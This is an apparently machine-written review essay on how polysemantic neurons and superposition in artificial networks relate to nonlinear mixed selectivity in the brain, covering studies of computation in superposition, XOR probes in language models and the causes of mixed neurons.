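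Black and colleagues' main proposal has more in common with nonlinear mixing than the footnote suggests. A ReLU network divides its activity space into regions called polytopes. Within each region, the same neurons are above threshold and the network behaves linearly. Black and colleagues argue that a direction can look polysemantic because it passes through several regions, each with a single meaning. When they scaled up the activity in one layer of an image-recognition network without changing its direction, the network sometimes classified the image differently. On this view, the meaning of a direction depends on which neurons are active, and a sum of fixed feature directions cannot express that dependence.

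He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) regard nonlinear mixed selectivity and polysemanticity as one phenomenon that neuroscience and interpretability research value differently. Neuroscientists emphasise that nonlinear mixed selectivity makes a population of neurons flexible and expressive, while interpretability researchers emphasise that polysemantic neurons are hard to explain. He and colleagues suggest that neuroscientists borrow sparse autoencoders from interpretability research to look for individual features in brain recordings, and that interpretability researchers study how polysemantic neurons make a network flexible.

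The exchange could be useful even if the two phenomena are different. Treating them as one is a problem because nonlinear mixed selectivity gets its flexibility from interactions between variables, which polysemantic neurons may lack. He and colleagues note a related mismatch in methods, since neuroscientists usually look for fewer underlying factors than there are neurons, whereas a sparse autoencoder looks for more. They regard the neuroscientists' choice as an assumption that could be relaxed.

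Shi and colleagues distinguish mixed selectivity, which concerns how neurons respond to combinations of task variables, from superposition, which concerns how many features a decoder can recover from a layer of fixed width. They argue that any comparison should specify how often the features occur, which readout is allowed and what that readout has to compute. The examples above support their view, since the neuron with activity f₁ − f₂ does well by one standard and badly by the other.

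In an earlier note, *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) also distinguishes two ways of spreading concepts over many neurons, composition and superposition. In composition, a few features describe many things by combining in different ways, as colours and shapes do. Olah argues that the two have very different consequences for generalisation and for which functions a linear readout can compute.

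Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in the brain. Their paper, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, defines mixed selectivity as one neuron representing several unrelated features. They reasoned that because the cortex contains such neurons, it may also store features in superposition. If so, some combinations of neurons should be easier to interpret than single neurons.

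To test this, they grouped images that evoked similar activity across a population and used the centre of each group as a direction. For each direction and each single neuron, they measured how similar the most strongly activating images looked. They also tested how well a program could predict, from such examples, which of two new images would activate a direction or neuron more. They applied the method to an artificial network and three sets of brain data. The first contained responses from 449 recording sites in the visual cortex of monkeys to 1,379 images of faces and objects, the second contained responses from 159 neurons in a face-selective area to 2,100 faces, and the third contained fMRI scans of eight people looking at thousands of photographs.

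In all of them, the directions were easier to interpret than single neurons or, in the fMRI data, than the small cubes of brain that the scanner measures. For the monkeys' face-selective neurons, the directions were also a closer match than single neurons to the variables found by artificial networks trained to disentangle faces. An earlier analysis of the same recordings had emphasised how well single neurons matched those variables.

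Superposition predicts these results, but so does a rotation, in which a population stores its features at right angles to each other but out of line with its neurons. Combinations of neurons would then also be easier to interpret than single neurons. Evidence for superposition would have to show more recoverable features than dimensions. The closest result comes from the artificial network, where 512 directions in a layer of 256 neurons were about as interpretable as 128 directions. However, Klindt and colleagues found that directions were easier to interpret than neurons even in untrained networks. These networks have not learned to store any features, so the advantage must come partly from the method. Images that evoke similar activity in a whole population probably look more alike than images that excite the same neuron.

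A later version of their theory, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026), states that there is ample evidence that neural networks linearly represent more concepts than they have neurons, and connects this to neural coding in biological systems. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, found that replacing the neurons of artificial vision networks with sparse autoencoder features made the networks match brain responses more closely. This suggests that superposition in artificial networks can hide some of their resemblance to the brain. It does not show that the brain uses superposition, because the researchers separated the features only in the artificial networks.

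## Conjunctions computed by shared artificial neurons

A network can store a feature such as "blue triangle" in superposition only after some neurons have computed it from "blue" and "triangle". If those neurons also help represent many other features, they are both polysemantic and nonlinearly mixed-selective. Research on such neurons can support three claims. The weakest is that a probe, a linear readout that researchers train on the network's activity, can recover the conjunction. A stronger claim is that the network uses the conjunction to produce its output. The third is that training selected for the conjunction because computing it reduced the network's errors.

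### One neuron for many pairs

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) presents a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs. Each feature is 0 or 1, and only a few are 1 at once. The obvious design uses one neuron to compute ReLU(a + b − 1) for each pair of features a and b, so 100 features would need 4,950 neurons.

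In the shared design, each neuron connects to a random subset of the features, adds up their values, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it responds whenever at least two of its features are active. A linear readout computes the AND of features i and j by averaging the neurons that connect to both.

Suppose there are 100 features and 1,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each feature with probability 0.1. A typical neuron then connects to ten features and responds to 45 different pairs, and a typical pair shares ten neurons. If i and j are the only active features, all ten neurons they share output 1, so the readout, which is the average of those outputs, is 1. If i and a third feature k are active instead, the readout should be 0. But on average one of the ten neurons also connects to k and outputs 1, so the readout is 0.1.

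The table gives the average readout for other numbers of active features. The interaction is the readout for "both" plus the readout for "neither", minus twice the readout for "one".

| Other active features | Neither i nor j active | One active | Both active | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.59 |
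| 20 | 1.12 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.12 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer on average when one or two other features are active. No single threshold works if as many as 20 others can be active, because the readout is 2.0 when only one of the pair is active alongside 20 others, but 1 when both of the pair are active and no other features are.

Errors also vary between pairs. Of the ten neurons that i and j share, none might connect to k, or three might. About once in 600 cases, five or more do, and the readout reaches 0.5 when it should be 0. Hänni and colleagues reduce such errors by using more neurons and sparser connections. For a fixed error and a fixed number of active features, the layer's width then has to grow only with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. Shi and colleagues calculate that this factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features. One neuron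 per pair would take 500 billion neurons, so the saving at that size is much smaller than one might expect from the formula.

### What sparse features add

Each neuron in this design behaves like the neuron ab from the XOR example when its other features are inactive. Like the layer Barak, Rigotti and Fusi used to model the brain, this layer has random connections, a nonlinearity and a linear readout.

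Hänni and colleagues proved that every AND can be decoded from a wide enough layer without their particular connections, as long as the weights follow a bell curve around zero and the ReLU neurons have no added threshold. The readout compares neurons whose weights for i and j have the same sign with neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and only i is active, both groups have an average output of 0.40. If i and j are both active, the averages are 0.80 and 0.33. The difference between the groups therefore signals the conjunction, although the layer wasn't trained to compute it and nothing uses it.

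The design depends on sparse features because another active input to a shared neuron removes the interaction between two features. Suppose a neuron connects to i, j and k, and k is active. Its output is then 0, 1 or 2 when neither, one or both of i and j are active, so their effects add. With 20 other features active, most of the shared neurons behave this way, which is why the interaction in the table falls to 0.12.

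Sparsity also reduces the number of feature combinations the layer has to distinguish. A hundred binary features have about 10³⁰ possible combinations, but only 166,751 of them have three or fewer active features. Hänni and colleagues require only functions of a few features at a time, whereas the theory of mixed selectivity requires every function of its variables.

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network on the same task to see whether it would find such a design. Most runs used 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, three of them active at a time. The network learned a denser design, in which each neuron gave every input one of two weights (typically about 0.1 or −0.25) in no apparent pattern. The readout for each pair added the outputs of the neurons whose weights for the two inputs matched and subtracted the outputs of all the others, which is the same comparison that works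 in a random layer.

Training did select for conjunctions here, because the task was to output them. It produced shared neurons even when the layer was wide enough to give each of the 4,950 pairs its own neuron, so a shortage of neurons can't fully explain the sharing. Separate neurons could have solved the task perfectly, so the sharing may reflect which solutions are easy to reach by training. Newgas found that when ten or more inputs were active, the network tended toward worse solutions, such as adding the two inputs instead of computing their AND.

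### Storing features is cheaper than computing them

A readout with a threshold can detect an AND without any nonlinear mixed neurons, because AND is one of the 14 functions it can compute from two pure neurons. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a layer needs if it stores features in random directions and a separate threshold unit detects each pair. For 10,000 features with ten active, its formulas give roughly 1,150 to 1,850 dimensions, depending on how reliable the outputs must be and whether the thresholds are tuned. The stored features are in superposition, but detecting all the pairs takes about 50 million threshold units.

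Hänni and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the weighted sum itself to be close to 0 or 1 without a threshold. A later neuron can then use the AND in another sum, such as the one for XOR.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a lower limit on the number of neurons needed when the inputs and outputs are both in superposition. Their networks must be able to compute any chosen list of ANDs, and the weights determine which list is computed. Specifying a list of M ANDs takes about M log M bits. A layer of n neurons has n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least about √(M log M). By contrast, storing M sparse features takes only about log M dimensions.

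Ignoring constant factors, storing a million outputs takes about 20 dimensions, and computing them takes at least 4,500 neurons. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to this limit, with about √M × log M neurons for M outputs, or 20,000 in this example.

The design of Hänni and colleagues can use fewer neurons than this limit seems to allow. Shi and colleagues point out that it always computes the same set of ANDs, so its weights don't have to specify which ones to compute. The limit therefore applies to a type of network that can compute any list of ANDs, and a network for one particular list may be smaller. Even so, an estimate of how many features a layer can store may far exceed the number of new features it can compute.

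### The dispute over compressed computation

In 2025, Braun and colleagues reported a small network that seemed to have learned to compute in superposition. It had 50 ReLU neurons and was trained to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. A network that computed 50 of these outputs perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 0.083 per active feature. The trained network had a lower error, apparently because it computed all 100 nonlinear functions with its 50 neurons.

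Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to an unintended effect of the network's design. The network passed its inputs through a random embedding, which mixed them slightly, and added the result to its output. This was equivalent to adding a small weighted sum of the other inputs to each target. The network could reduce its error by fitting that sum, which doesn't require computing 100 ReLUs.

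The advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing. A network trained with mixing also lost its advantage after further training without it. Stronger mixing produced a larger advantage, up to a point. Shi and colleagues note that these curves come from single runs without error bars, but the tests all suggest that mixing caused the advantage.

Heimersheim, who co-wrote that critique, then helped find a version that does seem to compute in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and changed how training measured errors. With the usual squared error, the network still learned half of the functions and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Every exponent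 above 2 that they tried had this effect.

Each feature in the new network activated its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. To test whether these sets identified the features, the researchers moved the activity that one feature produced to another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the strongest output was then the second feature's. The sharing was therefore part of how this network worked. Whether sharing arose depended on the measure of error. By the fourth-power measure, a network that computed only half the functions had about 28 times the error of the trained one.

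However, the shared neurons in this network don't compute useful conjunctions, because the correct output for one feature never depends on another. If two features share a neuron and have the values 1 and −1, their contributions roughly cancel and the neuron stays silent, although it would fire for the first feature alone. This is nonlinear mixed selectivity by definition, but here it only causes errors. The network also makes its outputs smaller than they should be, which limits how much an active feature leaks into the outputs of the others.

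Networks with many layers have to stop such errors from building up, so Hänni and colleagues added layers that push noisy values back towards 0 or 1. They also cite experiments on the language model GPT-2 small in which small changes to the activity hardly affected the output, and call this weak evidence of error correction. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions further evidence from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who found error correction specific to individual features in large language models.

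### XOR probes in language models

Language models contain decodable conjunctions that seem to have no use. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) ran LLaMA-2-13B on 3,000 statements about which country a city is in. Half of the statements contained "not", and each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:". Marks recorded the activity of one layer at the final full stop and trained linear probes on 80% of the statements. On the rest, a probe identified the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains not" almost perfectly.

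A probe can reach 75% accuracy by responding to either feature, so 75% is the baseline. Marks also split the statements by whether they contained "not" and subtracted each group's average activity. A probe could then no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the XOR. Rigotti and colleagues used similar reasoning when they removed the average effect of task type from the activity of prefrontal neurons and could still decode task type.

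One explanation is that the model benefits from computing XORs. For example, whether a statement that may be negated is true depends on the XOR of "the city is in that country" and "the statement contains not". A model might therefore routinely combine "not" with many features, even if it uses only some of the results. More broadly, early layers might compute many combinations before the model has determined which ones it will need.

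The XORs could instead be by-products. A language model may compute one feature slightly differently when another is present, because the two share neurons or attention heads (components that move information between words). If the difference is consistent, a probe can use it to recover the XOR. Hänni and colleagues' analysis shows that even a random layer can make this possible, and they suggest it as a possible explanation for Marks's findings. They also warn that a successful probe may not be strong evidence that a model uses a concept. A third, intermediate possibility is that the model computes many useful features that each correlate weakly with the conjunction, and the probe adds them up.

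To test whether random mixing was enough, Marks shuffled the model's weights. A probe could still detect "Alice" and "not", but its accuracy for their XOR did not exceed 75%. This counts against the idea that any network with this architecture would make the XOR decodable. It doesn't contradict the theorem about random layers, because the theorem assumes a wide layer with few active features, and in a shuffled model the rest of the sentence may obscure a weak interaction. It also doesn't rule out interference between learned computations, since shuffling destroys those too.

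Others who discussed the post proposed further controls, including training small networks on tasks that give them no reason to compute XORs and building a network by hand with no part intended to compute them. If probes still found XORs, this would support the by-product explanation. To show that a model uses an XOR, however, researchers would have to change the XOR in the model's activity without changing the separate features, and see whether the output changes.

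Early attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. In another language model, one commenter's probes reached at least 90% accuracy for a name and for the sentiment of a product review, but no more than 75% for their XOR. In the much smaller Pythia-70m, another commenter found accuracy above 75% only in the last layer at one stage of training. These informal checks suggest that models don't make every XOR decodable.

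Marks was also puzzled that ordinary probes generalise. A truth probe trained only on statements that begin with "Alice:" worked well on those that begin with "Bob:". If the XOR affected activity as strongly as the two features themselves, the conditions would form a tetrahedron, and the probe would perform at chance on the "Bob:" statements. Probes transferred less well from statements without "not" to statements with it.

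Principal component analysis suggests that the reason is the weakness of the XOR signal. "Not" appeared in the first component and the name in the third, but the XOR was visible only in later components, which capture less variation. This resembles the lifted square described earlier, where a weak interaction makes XOR decodable but hardly disturbs generalisation. A weak XOR fits the by-product explanation, though a model might also represent a conjunction weakly if it is seldom useful.

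### Measures from neuroscience in language models

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) used CCGP and parallelism scores to study Llama and Qwen models. They gave the models a text version of the hidden-context task that patients with electrodes in their hippocampus had performed. It used four made-up words instead of images, and the answers were "left" or "right". To succeed, the models, like the patients, had to infer from a single mistake that every correct answer had reversed.

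The correct choice is an XOR of the word and the context. A language model chooses between "left" and "right" by comparing weighted sums of its final activity, so a model that answers correctly in both contexts must have combined word and context nonlinearly before that comparison. In this task, unlike in Marks's experiment, correct answers are evidence that the model uses a conjunction, but they don't show whether polysemantic neurons computed it.

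Zeng and Wang compared sessions in which models made the inference after a switch with sessions in which they didn't. The table gives the results from just before the models responded.

| Variable and measure | No inference | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Context, ordinary decoding | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Context, CCGP across words | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Context, parallelism score | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Word, ordinary decoding | 0.99 | 0.99 |
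| Word, CCGP across contexts | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Word, parallelism score | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The models represented the words in much the same way in sessions with and without successful inference, but their code for context was more abstract in the successful ones. This difference was clearest in the higher layers. Some of it might reflect model size, since larger models made the inference more often. Context was also easier to decode in the successful sessions, so the sessions differed in more than the geometry of the context code.

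Two training experiments avoid the problem of model size. After training on sequences from similar tasks, the models made the inference in 76% of sessions, up from 16%. CCGP for context rose from 0.59 to 0.67, and the parallelism score rose from 0.48 to 0.64. The researchers rewarded the models only for predicting the text, so the more abstract geometry came from learning the task.

In the other experiment, they trained the models' activity directly, rewarding parallel displacements for context, response and reward. This raised the share of sessions with inference from 16% to 43%. Applying the same training only to the lower layers gave a small, statistically insignificant improvement, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The experiment gives better evidence than a probe can that the geometry affects behaviour, although the training may also have changed other things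 in the models.

Both experiments concern abstraction, which depends on keeping interactions weak or consistent. Zeng and Wang decoded all 35 balanced groupings of eight conditions, as Bernardi and colleagues did in monkeys, but based their conclusions on the code for context. A high CCGP for context doesn't mean that shattering dimensionality is high. The gains from training for parallel displacements are therefore not evidence that diverse nonlinear mixing helps language models.

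## Why networks mix or separate their variables

A network may mix variables because doing so reduces its errors, because of how its connections happened to be set at the start, or because mixed neurons require fewer resources or learn faster. The cause matters for judging polysemantic neurons, because a network can contain mixed neurons that don't help it. A shortage of dimensions, the cause interpretability researchers have cited most often, is only one of several.

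### Random connections

Mixing requires no learning, as the random layers described earlier show. Suppose a neuron receives a fixed random input for each value of two binary variables, with all four inputs drawn from the same bell curve around zero. The neuron fires in a condition if its two inputs add up to more than zero. On average, a third of these neurons fire in two conditions that share a value, so they are pure. Another third fire in one condition or in three, so they are nonlinear mixed. The rest always fire or never fire. Half of the neurons that distinguish between conditions are therefore nonlinear mixed, and a higher threshold increases that share.

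None of these neurons can compute XOR. Recordings from human neurons suggest that dendrites can, which would give a single cell another way to produce mixed responses.

In *Hebbian Learning in a Random Network Captures Selectivity Properties of the Prefrontal Cortex* (2017), Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues tested whether random wiring is enough to explain the selectivity of prefrontal neurons. They compared a random network with recordings from the two-object memory task. The real neurons showed significantly more mixed selectivity than the model's, even when other parameters were matched.

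The researchers then added Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the cells on both sides are active together. If a model neuron happens to fire most for object A in the recall task, this rule strengthens its inputs from both "object A" and "recall", so it responds more strongly to the combination. This increased mixed selectivity and brought the model closer to the recordings. The model also matched the recordings on other measures, including noise and the share of conditions to which neurons responded.

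This simple rule uses no information about whether the animal answered correctly. Prefrontal neurons could therefore become as mixed as they are even if the brain does not select for mixing that helps a linear readout. The readout would still benefit from varied conjunctions, however they arose. But if mixing can arise this way, the amount found in recordings is weak evidence that the brain needs it.

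### Features that collide by chance

Polysemantic neurons can also form in a network with more than enough neurons for its features. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this in *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023), using a small network with n features and m neurons, where m ≥ n. Each feature i has a list of weights, wᵢ, one per neuron, which start at random values. The network receives one feature at a time and has to reproduce it. When feature i is present, the neurons' activities are wᵢ, and the network estimates each feature j as ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ).

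The estimates are perfect if every wᵢ has length 1 and no two have a positive dot product. Giving each feature its own neuron achieves this. Two features can also share a neuron, with weights of 1 and −1, because the ReLU turns the negative estimate into zero.

Training also penalised the total size of the neurons' activities, and this makes each feature's weights compete. The pressure to reproduce the feature increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all of them at the same constant rate, λ. If other features don't interfere, a weight grows only when its size exceeds

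λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²)

where |wᵢ| is the length of wᵢ. For example, if λ is 0.001 and the squared length is 0.99, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.15 grows and a weight of 0.08 shrinks. The threshold rises as small weights disappear, until a single neuron represents the feature. This is usually the neuron that had the largest weight at the start.

Two features start with their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If those weights have the same sign, each feature raises the network's estimate of the other, and training drives one or both off the neuron. If the signs differ, neither feature causes an error and both stay. This happens half the time, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

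n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across this range roughly matched these predictions. The expected number falls to one only when the layer has about 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature.

The activity of such a neuron is f₁ − f₂, the same as in the smallest example of superposition, but here other neurons are free, so sharing one has no benefit. Shi and colleagues point out that the responses alone don't reveal which cause produced them.

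How often this happens in real networks is uncertain. The features in the experiment never occurred together, so sharing a neuron never caused an error. One commenter predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much rarer, and perhaps vanish, if features often occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that this assumption mattered, but replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely coincide in practice. They also acknowledged that real training seldom uses their penalty on activity, but their later paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports that noise in the neurons can also cause accidental sharing.

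Widening the layer takes many neurons because the number required grows with the square of the number of features. Changing how the network is trained may take fewer resources. Lecomte and colleagues suggest replacing a shared neuron with two copies, halving their outgoing weights, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and training further in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) had already found that when features were very sparse, small networks developed more monosemantic neurons if weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights, acted more slowly. These networks also needed longer training because each rare feature appeared less often.

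### Mixed neurons that learn faster

Some mixing is too orderly to be accidental. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ReLU networks can develop mixed neurons because those neurons learn fastest. They grouped neurons that switch on for the same inputs into pathways, each of which acts as a linear network, and calculated how quickly each pathway learns.

They first applied this method to a variant of XOR. Two inputs, x and y, are each 1 or −1, and the correct output is their product. A third input equals the correct output multiplied by a positive number Δ, so it also contains the answer, but the signal is weak when Δ is small. A network can read the third input directly, or it can use a conjunctive solution, in which four groups of neurons each respond to one combination of x and y. The researchers calculated that a network learns the direct solution faster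 when Δ is above √(2/3), or about 0.82, and the conjunctive solution faster when Δ is below that. Networks with 128 hidden neurons behaved like whichever solution was faster, so at low Δ they computed conjunctions even though the third input already contained the answer.

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, derived the same switching point without considering learning speed. They calculated the smallest sum of squared weights that each solution needs, which is 4/Δ for the direct solution and 8/√(2 + Δ²) for the conjunctive one. When Δ is 0.5, the conjunctive solution has the smaller sum (5.3 versus 8), because reading a faint input takes large weights. When Δ is 1, the direct solution has the smaller sum (4 versus 4.6). Both explanations predict the same switch, so observing it cannot show which one is responsible.

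In Jarvis and colleagues' main task, the network receives an item and a context and has to list the item's properties. Some properties apply in every context and others in only one. In the trained network, one pathway was active in every context and learned the average output. With three contexts, each of the three remaining pathways was active in two of them, so no neurons were reserved for a single context.

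A simple calculation shows how shared pathways can produce an output specific to one context. It excludes the pathway that is always active and sets a property's target value to 1 in context 1 and 0 in the other two contexts.

| Pathway | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in contexts 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | off |
| Active in contexts 1 and 3 | 0.5 | off | 0.5 |
| Active in contexts 2 and 3 | off | −0.5 | −0.5 |
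| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each pathway produces output in contexts where the property should be absent, and another pathway cancels that output. With C contexts, the network has C of these pathways, each active in C − 1 contexts, so more contexts share each pathway as contexts are added. Adding a second hidden layer hardly changed this pattern.

Pathways shared between contexts prevail because a pathway learns faster when its inputs and outputs are more strongly correlated over the examples on which it is active. Jarvis and colleagues proved that removing inputs or outputs from a pathway can only slow its learning. In their simulations, pathways active in two contexts learned faster than pathways active in one.

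The task requires nonlinear neurons, because an item's properties depend on the context, but it does not require them to be shared in this way. The trained network still depends on the sharing, because disturbing one pathway would disrupt the cancellation. A mixed neuron can therefore be essential to one network even if another could do the same job without it. The result comes from small networks and a highly structured task, and the researchers warn that their method explains little when a network has many different pathways.

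### Why one variable per neuron can save energy

Other pressures push networks towards separating their variables. The 45-degree rotation described earlier loses no information, but it requires adding a constant to keep the rotated neurons' firing rates from going negative, which uses energy. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, showed that the need to save this energy favours pure neurons.

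Suppose x and y vary independently between −1 and 1. A neuron that encodes x alone needs an added constant of 1 to keep its firing rate from going negative. A neuron that encodes 0.8x − 0.6y needs 1.4, because x can be at its lowest when y is at its highest. If x and y have equal variances, the two neurons vary by the same amount, but the mixed one has a higher average rate. Whittington and colleagues measured energy as the mean squared firing rate, which is the variance plus the square of the average. They proved that when the variables are independent and the population's total variance is fixed, each neuron encodes at most one variable in the lowest-energy codes.

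A second theorem covers networks that receive the variables already mixed. The published version left out some necessary assumptions, including that each neuron's activity is a linear function of the variables. The corrected theorem therefore compares pure neurons with linear mixed ones, so it does not show that pure neurons use less energy than conjunctive ones.

Whittington and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of six independent variables. Small linear networks separated the variables only if their activity could not be negative and training penalised both large activities and large weights. When a deeper network received nonlinearly distorted inputs, its early layers kept the variables mixed and its later layers separated them. According to the researchers, the early layers have to mix the variables to undo the distortion.

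### Which combinations occur

In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found that whether a network separates its variables depends mainly on whether they can take their extreme values together. If every combination of extremes occurs, the most energy-efficient code has one variable per neuron, even when the variables are correlated.

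Suppose x and y can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine combinations. The pure code has two neurons with rates x + 1 and y + 1. The mixed code has two neurons with rates (x − y)/√2 + c and (x + y)/√2 + c, where c is the smallest constant that keeps both rates from being negative. The table gives the total energy of each code if all the combinations that occur are equally common.

| Combinations that occur | Constant c | Energy, pure code | Energy, mixed code |
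|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 1.41 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| All except x = 0, y = 0 | 1.41 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| All except the four in which neither is 0 | 0.71 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Removing the central combination makes x and y statistically dependent, but the pure code remains more efficient. The mixed code becomes more efficient when the four corners are removed, because x and y are then never extreme together. This reduces the range of x + y and x − y, so the mixed neurons need a smaller constant. Under Dorrell and colleagues' exact condition, removing even one corner of this grid is enough for the best code to include some mixed neurons.

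The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks. In one experiment, a network saw an image with a single bright pixel and had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. Removing corner combinations of these two variables from the training images made the neurons more mixed, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. Correlations that preserved the corners had a smaller effect.

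The theory might also explain why grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations, mixed position with reward in one experiment but not in another. In the first, from 2019, their firing patterns warped towards places where rats found rewards. In the second, the patterns rotated but still encoded only position. Whittington and colleagues had attributed the difference to whether position and reward were independent, but Dorrell and colleagues object that they were not independent in either experiment. In the first, however, rewards stayed in fixed places throughout the day, which made some combinations of position and reward impossible. In the second, the animals also spent time searching for randomly placed rewards. In Dorrell and colleagues' simulations, networks mixed position and reward only when every room had fixed rewards.

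The mixed code in the table is only a rotation of the pure one, so it saves energy but doesn't let a linear readout compute anything new. The theory also assumes that the network encodes every combination perfectly, however rare. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, very rare combinations stopped mattering. A network might therefore treat sparse features that rarely occur together as if they never did.

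Some apparent mixing may be an artifact of leaving a correlated variable out of the analysis, such as the paw movements in the wheel task. Dorrell and colleagues reproduced this error by simulating an animal tracking three objects. Neurons that encoded only one object looked mixed if the analysis omitted that object.

### Noise that grows with activity

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) shows that noise can also lead networks to separate their variables. The researchers trained networks with four inputs and four outputs, where each output was a nonlinear function of one input, and added noise to every neuron during training. When the noise was the same size whatever the neuron's activity, the networks mixed the inputs. When it grew with activity, as it does in real neurons, the networks developed a separate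 set of neurons for each input.

The reason lies in the extra error that noise causes in the next layer. For a neuron with activity h, this error is proportional to

(sum of the squared outgoing weights) × |h|^α

where α is 0 for constant noise, 1 if the variance of the noise is proportional to activity, and 2 if it is proportional to the square of activity. When α is 0, only the weights matter, and rotating the code leaves their total unchanged. Otherwise the error also depends on how activity is divided among the neurons. Qian and colleagues then removed the noise and penalised this quantity directly, which also produced separate neurons. Constant penalties on squared weights did not.

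When the task required the network to combine two of the inputs, it combined them in a single layer and kept everything else separate. The network also needed many examples to learn to separate the variables, because it had to learn that each output did not depend on the other inputs. The number needed grew exponentially with the number of variables. The researchers estimated that if one variable takes about ten examples, four would take tens of thousands.

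This seems to contradict the finding that noise can cause accidental polysemantic neurons, but the results probably differ because the inputs did. Lecomte and colleagues presented features one at a time, so sharing a neuron caused no interference. Qian and colleagues varied all four inputs on every example, so a mixed network had to cancel the irrelevant ones, and noise made the cancellation inexact. Johnston and colleagues found that mixing protected a code against noise, but in their work each neuron represented a specific combination and the decoder did not have to cancel irrelevant inputs.

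Several of these causes can act on the same network. They differ in what would increase or eliminate the mixing, and in what the network gains from it.

| Cause | Prediction | Is the mixing functional? |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections and a threshold | Mixed neurons exist before any training | It can help a linear readout, but nothing selected it for that |
| Hebbian learning | Experience strengthens responses to combinations that already drive a neuron | As above |
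| Nonlinear dendrites | Single cells can respond to XOR without a mixed layer before them | Yes, if the animal's task uses the combination |
| Shortage of dimensions | Sharing declines as the layer widens or as features coincide more often | Yes, for storing more features |
| Chance collisions | Some neurons are shared despite spare width, and the pairs of features differ between training runs | No |
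| Learning speed | Neurons are active in most contexts, and increasingly so as contexts are added | The trained network relies on it, but another design could do the task |
| Energy cost | Neurons mix variables whose extremes never coincide, and separate those whose extremes do | It saves energy, but linear mixing adds no new functions |
| Noise that grows with activity | Neurons separate variables except where the task combines them | Yes, where mixing remains because the task needs it |

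## What audits and interventions show in trained artificial networks

The networks in the previous sections were mostly small, with features that researchers chose in advance. In a large trained network, researchers can instead audit the neurons by checking whether the inputs that activate each one have anything in common. They can also remove, split or restrict neurons and measure how the network then performs.

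### Counting the jobs of a neuron

Cammarata recalls two audits from 2023 that could explain few of the neurons in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a rubric with a maximum of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, in a project that Cammarata started, had a language model write explanations of neurons. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

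Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports very different figures for the language model Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can have positive or negative outputs, so Cammarata counts the two sides, or poles, separately. In preliminary audits, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the percentages a rough guide. The models, tools and criteria all changed after 2023, so comparing the figures does not measure how much cleaner the neurons themselves have become.

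Counting poles can also make a network look less polysemantic than counting neurons would. In the smallest example of superposition, a neuron with activity f₁ − f₂ has a positive pole for one feature and a negative pole for another. This audit would record two poles that each represent one feature, even if the features were unrelated.

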